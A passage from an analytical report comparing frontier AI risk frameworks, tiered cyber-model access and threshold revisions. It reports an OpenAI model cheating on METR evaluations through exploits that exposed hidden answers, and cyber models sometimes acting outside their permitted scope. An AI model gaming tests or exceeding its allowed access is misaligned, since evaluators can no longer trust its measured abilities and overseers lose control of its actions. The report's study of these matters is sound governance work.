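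METR does not consider any of the three values a robust measurement. The highest is about 24 times the lowest, and the choice between them changes how Sol compares with other models. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* points out that 11.3 hours would put Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, while 270 hours would be nearly seven working weeks. METR had estimated the horizon of an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 2 hours 42 minutes. The interval for that estimate, 75 to 350 minutes, was also wide, but narrow enough for an evaluator to use.

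METR still concluded that Sol did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for AI self-improvement. It relied on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is reasonable for a threshold as high as Critical, because Sol would have had to be far ahead of every other model to cross it. The argument would be weaker for a threshold closer to the current frontier. An evaluator who relies on a trend will also miss any sudden break from it.

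The conclusion was also not fully independent. OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the report, and OpenAI could have blocked conclusions that depended on confidential information. METR says the review did not change METR's conclusions or tone, and asks readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

How to count cheating depends on what the evaluator wants to classify. An exploit that exposes a hidden answer is little evidence that Sol can do a long programming task, so it shouldn't raise the model's time horizon. But it is direct evidence that Sol can attack a computer system, and a cyber evaluator should record it. METR thinks the wording of the instructions can also affect how often a model cheats. Testers should therefore publish the instructions with the results, and score the attempts in more than one way, as METR did.

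### Tiered access

A cyber level affects customers mainly through tiered access, in which a developer gives people different versions of a model, or different safeguards, depending on how much it trusts them. Since April 2026, the leading American developers have offered their strongest cyber models only through such programmes.

Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave about 50 partners, including Microsoft, Apple and Google, access to Claude Mythos. R&D World reported that Mozilla used the model to fix 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as an earlier Claude model had found. Across all the partners, Mythos flagged more than 10,000 previously unknown serious flaws. A developer might therefore prefer restricted access to no release, because defenders could repair the software before attackers had a comparable model.

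OpenAI's programme, Daybreak, has had two tiers for approved users since August. Daybreak Blue is for everyday defensive work, such as reviewing code and responding to incidents. Daybreak Red is for organisations that test attacks with permission. The table shows the combinations that the programme's help page listed at the end of November and adds each model's cyber level.

| Model | Cyber level | Without Daybreak | Daybreak Blue | Daybreak Red |
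|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | High | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra | Critical | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards, unless the organisation also has Red approval | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Critical | Standard safeguards | Standard safeguards | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | High | No access | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | Critical | No access | No access | Fewer refusals, with separate approval |

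Access depends partly on a model's level. A user with Blue approval gets fewer refusals from a High general-purpose model, but usually not from a Critical one. Models at the same level can also differ in access. GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6-Cyber are both High, but only Sol is open to ordinary customers. The main difference is that OpenAI trained the cyber model to refuse much less. In effect, OpenAI classifies the combination of a model's capability, its remaining safeguards and its user.

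GPT-6 Cyber has the strictest conditions. An organisation needs Red approval, separate approval for the model and a verified security set-up before it can begin. ETV Bharat reported that the model reproduced 1,724 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of a widely used operating system, and built working exploits for 948 of them, compared with 166 for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same testing system. OpenAI's launch post of 5 November, *GPT‑6 Cyber*, describes a model trained to stay within the limits that researchers set. Without special instructions, it avoided services outside its permitted scope in 99.93% of tests, compared with 94.49% for GPT-5.6-Cyber. These OpenAI figures imply that violations fell from about 1 in 18 tests to about 1 in 1,400.

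OpenAI continues to monitor Daybreak users after approving them, has required hardware security keys for individual accounts since September, and forbids customers from passing their access to others. The lower refusal rate is off by default, so an approved user has to turn it on. This limits the damage if a thief takes over an account or an agent uses the wrong setting.

Some security researchers complain that the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage against attackers, who can use openly published models with the guardrails removed, according to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026). When attackers can get a similar model elsewhere, a restriction prevents less harm, so the error-cost rule should treat a miss as less harmful. A false alarm still harms defenders at least as much as before. If a miss goes from 20 times as harmful as a false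 alarm to 4 times, the cut-off rises from 4.8% to 20%. A developer should therefore review its access rules whenever a strong open model appears, even if its own model hasn't changed.

### Moving a model down or rewriting a threshold

A developer should move a model to a lower level when new evidence brings the probability that it belongs at the higher level below the cut-off. This is most likely after a precautionary designation, because the developer never had firm evidence for the higher level. Better tests might show, for example, that Kestrel fails all 59 runs with a strong harness and no safeguards. The developer could then remove restrictions that were only making work harder for defenders.

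A model's age alone is no reason to lower its capability level. The weights don't become less capable, while harnesses improve and people discover new ways to use the model. Adding filters doesn't lower the level either. A developer that removes dangerous knowledge from the weights has made a new model and should test it from the beginning. That test should include an attempt to train the knowledge back in, since someone who stole the weights could try the same thing.

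Rewriting a threshold is a bigger step because it can change every model's level at once, but there are good reasons to do it. The Frontier Model Forum expects some capabilities that look advanced today to become ordinary defensive practice. Threat models also change, as they had to after the Hugging Face incident. A scale can also turn out to have too few levels, as OpenAI's has in cybersecurity.

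The danger is that a company will change a threshold because its own model has just crossed it. OpenAI's revision of its framework became public on 18 August, eleven days after the company first suspected that Astra was Critical. Most of the changes it has described since then make its requirements stricter. In November, OpenAI said it was training frontier models without live internet access and requiring stronger evidence of aligned behaviour throughout training. It has also begun to use safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose. These require the developer to justify going ahead even if no test has shown a dangerous capability.

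Altman and Brockman's proposal would let companies raise the capability limits as confidence in safety techniques grew, but companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate each time a model was about to cross a limit. InfoCom reports that the proof for the first limit would focus on whether people can monitor the model, because OpenAI has found that monitoring becomes harder as capability increases. On that criterion, Astra would have needed more evidence than its predecessor, Sol, because it is harder to monitor. The proposal leaves open who would enforce the limits and what part governments would play, so a company might still judge its own proof.

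When a developer changes a threshold, it should classify its current models under both the old and new wording, publish both results, and explain which part of the threat model has changed. If a model's level falls and the developer can't point to a change in the threat model, outsiders have good reason to suspect that it rewrote the threshold to suit the model.

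## Comparing one classification scheme with another

A model's class means little without the name of the scheme and the version in force at the time. Even specialist reporters mix up versions. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) listed harmful persuasion among the risk areas in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, but it is not one of the three areas tracked in the 2025 version. Different companies' schemes are harder still to compare because they differ in which dangers they cover, where they set thresholds and what a developer must do when a model crosses one.

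### Seven tests for a scheme

Anyone comparing schemes can apply the same tests to each:

1. Which risks does it cover? Take a list of dangers that someone else compiled and look for each one in the scheme.
2. How clear are the cut-offs? Try to describe one test result that would put a model over the line and another that would leave it just under.
3. Would two assessors agree? Give them the same evidence separately and compare the levels they choose.
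4. Can outsiders see the evidence? If nobody publishes the results behind a level, everyone else has to take it on trust.
5. Whom does a class bind? Find out who must act when a model reaches a level, and what happens if they don't.
6. Who may change the rules, and do they have to explain the change?
7. How quickly does the scheme go out of date? One measure is the time between the first model at the lowest level and the first at the highest.

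The test of agreement needs a correction for luck. Suppose two assessors each sort the same 20 models into "High" and "below High". Each puts 16 models at High, and they agree on 16 of the 20, or 80%. Two people who handed out the same share of High labels at random would agree 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic, removes the agreement that chance would produce:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

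Here κ is 0.12/0.32, or about 0.38, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. Agreement can therefore reach 80% even when the threshold is vague, if most models get the same label. A developer could run this trial with two teams and the test results it already has.

OpenAI's cyber scale does badly on the test of ageing, since its models went from the lowest level to the top in seven months.

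Most schemes are voluntary, but California has given them some legal force. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) explains that the state can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation. The law gives companies a reason to make vague commitments, such as doing what is "appropriate", because these are harder to violate.

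### How the main schemes are built

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two levels for each of three kinds of capability. OpenAI last updated it on 15 April 2025. By August 2026 the company was rewriting it because its models were approaching or crossing thresholds that largely dated from 2023, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*.

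OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for "sufficiently minimizing" a risk. The blogger ailabwatch, in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, found the new structure more sensible than the old one but objected that the sections on safeguards don't specify how sure the company must be that a safeguard works. A filter that stops 90% of attack requests and one that stops 99.9% might both qualify. AI News' *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* reported that the company can also adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

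OpenAI's second document, the Frontier Governance Framework of May 2026, sets risk tiers for cyber offense, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. Unlike the Preparedness Framework, which OpenAI still calls the foundation of its approach, it has a separate category for harmful manipulation but not for AI self-improvement.

When Anthropic introduced its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, the policy used ascending AI Safety Levels (ASLs) to match dangerous capabilities with sets of safeguards. The company promised not to train models past certain thresholds unless it could guarantee adequate safeguards in advance. TuttoTech's *Anthropic ridimensiona la propria politica di sicurezza* (2026) reported that the company dropped this promise because models had come close to the thresholds and nobody could establish whether they had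 crossed them. In biology, the available tests could neither prove a high risk nor rule one out. Jared Kaplan, the company's chief scientist, also argued that if Anthropic stopped while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace.

Anthropic released version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) on 24 February and calls the policy a voluntary framework. It relies less on fixed thresholds and more on published argument. Version 3.4, in force since 8 July, contains recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap of planned safeguards, rules for Risk Reports, and a section on governance. Anthropic publishes a general Risk Report every three to six months. Senior executives, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, can veto decisions about big advances in capability.

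The reports argue for each claim separately. Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) covers its Mythos 5 model, an unnamed "Model 2" and others. It rates strong covert capabilities in these models as "unlikely" and unknown, severe, pervasive misalignment as "very unlikely". It also lists reasons these judgments could be wrong, including that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes, and includes Claude's review of the assessment. Such a report gives readers far more to check than a rating of "High" does, but "very unlikely" doesn't correspond to any level in a rival's scheme.

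Critics disagree about whether the new version is an improvement. The newsletter writer thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls it a plan of action rather than a set of commitments, because Anthropic can change the contents at any time and readers have to trust it. GovAI, an AI governance research centre, accepts in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* that the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose, but thinks a company does better to be honest about its constraints than to leave promises in place that it won't honour. The policy also changes fast. Anthropic issued version 3.1 on 2 April, and version 3.4 was the fourth revision in 134 days, so a citation without a version number doesn't show which text it refers to.

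Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels" for each kind of danger. Its 2025 version had the widest coverage of the twelve frameworks that Stelling and colleagues examined, and was the only one to include all of cyber offence, CBRN weapons, harmful manipulation and machine-learning research. It also covers instrumental reasoning, which could help a model undermine human control. But its wording is loose, with phrases such as "may be updated if deemed necessary".

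Meta's 2025 framework starts with a catastrophic outcome, describes threat scenarios that could lead to it, and lists the capabilities each scenario needs. The scenario for Cyber 1, for example, specifies a network with current updates and multi-factor login. Linking capabilities to outcomes in this way makes it easy to see why a capability matters. But the framework covers only cyber attacks and chemical and biological weapons, so it has no category for a model that automates AI research.

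The Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, use yellow and red lines. A model that crosses a yellow line triggers an early warning and needs stronger safeguards. If it crosses a red line, its developer should suspend development or release. The laboratory also tests other organisations' models. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) examines 13 models from Chinese and American developers, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Qwen3-max. When one team tests rival models with the same methods, differences in the results are less likely to come from differences between testers than when each company assesses its own models.

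The two schemes use similar words for separate dangers in AI research. OpenAI's levels for self-improvement concern how much a model speeds up research. Under "uncontrolled AI R&D", Liu and colleagues look mainly at "misevolution", in which an agent picks up unsafe shortcuts from its own stored memories or builds harmful tools and reuses them. A model could therefore do badly on the Shanghai test despite being slow at research, or pass it despite being very fast.

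The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI lists four systemic risks: CBRN weapons, loss of control, cyber offence and harmful manipulation. OpenAI's governance framework uses the same four categories. A developer can sign the code to demonstrate that it complies with the AI Act, and must then give its framework to the EU's AI Office. The code therefore has legal backing that the company frameworks lack in Europe. But each developer defines its own tiers within the four categories, so two signatories can both comply and still classify the same model differently.

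The table sets the schemes side by side and marks the gaps.

| Scheme | Cyber operations | State-sensitive uses | AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Preparedness Framework 2 | High and Critical levels | Biological and chemical weapons. Nuclear capability only under study. Gap: military use and spying | High and Critical levels |
| Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Gap: no formal threshold as of version 2.2 | Chemical and biological weapons. Gap: military use | Threshold tied to a doubling of the pace of progress |
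| Google DeepMind, 2025 version | Uplift level | CBRN weapons. Gap: military use | Levels for machine-learning research |
| Meta, 2025 version | Levels built on Cyber 1 and similar outcomes | Chemical and biological weapons. Gap: nuclear weapons and military use | Gap |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Yellow and red lines | Biological and chemical risks. Gap: military use | Covered, mostly as unsafe change in agents |
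| EU code | Listed risk, tiers left to developers | CBRN weapons. Gap: military use, which the AI Act excludes | Gap: no item of its own, though it bears on loss of control |

The middle column, state-sensitive uses, is the weakest. All six schemes deal with at least some weapons that states control, but none rates what an army or a spy agency does with a model, which country the user comes from, or who owns the system. Anthropic's usage policies forbid domestic surveillance and autonomous lethal use, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic revises AI safety pledge as competition heats up*. Those bans were central to its dispute with the Pentagon, so the most public argument of 2026 about a sensitive use was over rules outside the company's risk classification.

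### Grading the frameworks

The study by Stelling and colleagues is the most detailed attempt to score these documents. The researchers, who work at the non-profit SaferAI, based 65 criteria on standards from older dangerous industries such as aviation and nuclear power, then scored twelve companies on each one. A criterion can score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100%, and firm commitments score higher than phrases like "we may consider". One researcher scored each part first, two others checked for consistency, and the team published the quotation and reasoning behind every score.

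The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight. Risk identification covers finding dangers and working out how they could cause harm. Risk analysis covers the thresholds and how much risk the company will accept. Risk treatment covers safeguards, and risk governance covers who decides and who checks. The table lists the top five companies.

| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
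|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Median of all twelve | 16% | 17% | 21% | 20% | 18% |
| Best score on every criterion | 47% | 39% | 54% | 75% | 54% |

The last row describes an imaginary company that copied the best practice on each criterion from its rivals. It would score three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, where companies could borrow from banks and airlines. Even this company would score only 39% on analysis, so most of what the researchers wanted there was missing from every framework.

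Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept, and nearly all scored zero on looking for risks outside their chosen categories. Seven scored zero on internal audit. A company that scored zero on both can miss a new danger and have nobody inside whose job is to notice the omission.

The ranking is less reliable than the individual findings. If governance were excluded from the scores, OpenAI would lead Anthropic by 33% to 29%, Meta and Google DeepMind would tie at 23%, and G42, an Emirati company, would fall from third place to fifth. The study discloses that SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework. AI Lab Watch, which also counts research and other evidence of safety work, reached different results, giving Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%. The study's scores for Anthropic are also out of date, because they are based on version 2.2 of its policy.

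A more basic objection, which Stelling and colleagues raise themselves, is that a document may not describe what a company does. A company with careful staff and a short framework scores worse than one that writes good promises and ignores them. The scores also depend on whether a company has a threshold, not on whether the threshold is set at a sensible level.

Conduct has differed from the documents in both directions:

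- xAI promised in its framework to share evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. A draft of the framework had contained specific capability thresholds. The final version, published a month after Grok 4 came out, dropped them, and the model's results on cyber evaluations exceeded the ones in the draft.
- Anthropic, which scored highest, promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 by the time it reached ASL-3. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported that in May 2025 it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections without the detailed warning-sign tests for ASL-4. The company replied that a revision in October 2024 had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for ASL-4.
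- OpenAI went further than its framework required when it restricted internal work on Astra before deciding that the model was Critical.

Scoring documents is still worthwhile, because a written promise lets outsiders notice when a company breaks it. Obsolete could report on the ASL-4 promise only because Anthropic had published it. The scores are best read as a measure of how easily outsiders could hold a company to account, and they are a poor guide to which company is safest. They also leave out developers that publish no framework. At the time of the study, six companies, including Mistral AI and Zhipu AI, had not published the frameworks they promised at the 2024 Seoul summit, so they received no grade.

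### GPT-6 Astra under each scheme

Astra is a good model to classify under different schemes because OpenAI, Irregular and AISI have all published evidence on its cyber capability. Its level in OpenAI's own scheme is Critical.

Meta's Cyber 1 looks like the easiest match. On AISI's Zero Energy range, Astra broke into a hardened company network without human help, which is most of what Cyber 1 describes. But the test network was small, and Meta specifies a corporate-scale environment. The network's software also lacked the latest security updates, while Meta gives "fully patched" as an example of the protection it means. A strict assessor would conclude that Astra has come close to Cyber 1 but has not yet demonstrated it, though a more lenient one would point out that Astra had no internet access and might have done even better with it.

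Google DeepMind's cyber level requires an estimate of additional harm. Zero Energy provides evidence about the chance of success on one network, but nobody has published figures for Astra's uplift, the number of attacks or the damage. Astra could plausibly reach the level, but there isn't enough public evidence to show that it does.

Anthropic's threshold for AI research is even harder to apply, because an assessor would have to know how much Astra changed the pace of OpenAI's progress. OpenAI's published figures about its agents don't show this.

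Anthropic had previously looked for a sustained doubling of its pace and not found one, but its position changed in November. Playtech's *Anthropic a declanșat alarma privind inteligența artificială capabilă să se îmbunătățească singură* (2026) reported that the company's policy applies when staff observe or anticipate an acceleration equivalent to doubling the baseline pace. Citing Gizmodo, it also reported that Anthropic warned in its stock-market filing of 2 November that it might be nearing this threshold, and said in the version of 10 November to treat it as reached. Reaching the threshold does not mean that Claude can improve itself without people.

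The word "anticipate" in Anthropic's rule greatly affects the comparison. OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki has written that AI could help drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027. If OpenAI used Anthropic's rule, it might have to count that forecast as evidence. The August Risk Report records an updated threshold for automated AI research, so anyone comparing the November decision with earlier ones has to check which wording applied.

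The Shanghai researchers tested models available by 31 January 2026, seven months before Astra's release. They concluded that models could solve easy and medium hacking challenges but consistently failed those that needed long-range planning or complex reverse engineering. By 1 December, AISI had reported that Astra succeeded on Zero Energy, which required long-range planning. A placement based on the Shanghai researchers' February report would have been badly out of date within ten months.

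| Scheme | Cyber operations | AI research |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Critical | No Critical designation announced |
| Anthropic | No formal threshold as of version 2.2 | Not public: OpenAI's pace with and without Astra |
| Google DeepMind | Plausible. Not public: uplift and expected harm | Not public |
| Meta | Close to Cyber 1, not fully shown | No category |
| Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | Not among the 13 models tested | Not among the 13 models tested |
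| EU code | Relevant to cyber offence. Not public: OpenAI's reporting to the AI Office | Relevant to loss of control. Not public |
| US covered frontier model | Not public | Outside the designation |

The schemes that have a category for cyber capability agree that Astra's is serious where there is published evidence. The differences between the schemes' assessments of Astra are mostly gaps in what each one covers rather than contradictions.

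More testing wouldn't remove every difference. A model can reach OpenAI's Critical level by developing zero-day exploits for many hardened systems, even if it can't find its way through a company's network and therefore fails Cyber 1. Another model might meet Cyber 1 with well-known techniques, which would not count as the "novel" attack in OpenAI's other condition. Neither level implies the other, so no table could convert between them. Converting a "Critical" rating would require knowing which condition the model met, which the label doesn't specify.

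This matters in practice because Astra also counts as a competitor's model under other companies' schemes. Under version 3 of its policy, Anthropic would not stop developing a dangerous model if a rival had already released one that was comparable or better. Astra's release could therefore relax the limits on Anthropic's next model. OpenAI has a similar clause that depends on whether a rival's safeguards are comparable with its own. Each company makes these comparisons itself, without a shared scale.

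### One common scale or several

OpenAI argues for common standards from its own experience. In *People must remain in control of the future*, it says it makes serious safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories work to comparable standards. When it paused training and evaluation of its most capable models in September, it took on a competitive burden that its rivals did not. A common threshold would spread that burden. It would also make clauses about competitors less dangerous, since Stelling and colleagues warn that companies that measure their risk against one another could all lower their standards.

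Pachocki has proposed perplexity as the shared measure. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) gives OpenAI's figures for log-perplexity, where lower is better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, at about 0.76, began to solve open mathematics problems, and OpenAI expects further large changes at around 0.68 to 0.70.

Perplexity would have to be measured precisely to work as a threshold. The difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 was only 0.08, the same as the distance from 0.76 to 0.68. If two companies' test texts differed enough to shift the score by 0.02, that would be a quarter of the distance. Perplexity could give a clear cut-off if developers shared a test set, which most schemes don't provide, but a single score can't distinguish one danger from another.

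One argument for having several schemes is that companies learn from each other, which Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which safety practice made them choose Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in that practice. If every company used the same fixed scale, none could gain recruits by having a better one. But imitation can also lower standards, and GovAI worries that other developers will use Anthropic's third version as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

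Using several schemes together can also reduce the chance of missing a dangerous model. If three independent schemes each miss a dangerous model 30% of the time, all three will miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3³). But adding schemes increases false alarms. If each scheme wrongly flags 10% of harmless models, at least one will wrongly flag about 27% of them.

The existing schemes are far from independent. Their designers read the same research, use many of the same benchmarks and mostly choose from the same short list of dangers. Since nearly every company scored zero on looking for new kinds of risk, all the schemes could miss a danger outside that list. A thirteenth framework of the same type would do little to prevent this. The Shanghai scheme adds more, because its researchers test for collusion between agents and for self-replication as separate risks.

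On balance, it is better to standardise the evidence behind a classification than the levels. If every developer ran the same tests and reported the conditions in full, a Meta assessor could judge Astra against Cyber 1 and a Google DeepMind assessor could begin to estimate expected harm. They could still disagree about where to draw the lines between levels, but readers could see why. The World Internet Conference similarly calls for evaluations that produce "comparable, interpretable and reviewable evidence". The EU code already provides a common list of risks without prescribing the tiers.

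Separate levels need a shared minimum, or the clauses about competitors will weaken every scheme towards the level of the weakest. Amodei's outline for legislation would set one by requiring risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedding outside evaluators in companies, imposing speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and regulating the pace of frontier development. OpenAI's proposal would also set one, under standards that allow different technical approaches.

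A minimum also needs someone to enforce it, and Pachocki's plan does not specify who would, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Chief Scientist Proposes Industry AI Limits Tied to Perplexity Intelligence Metric* (2026). Governments are the obvious candidates, but few are ready. The World Internet Conference assessed 24 countries and found that most had relatively well-prepared institutions but were weaker in technical evaluation and verification. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting AI incidents and sharing information about near misses.
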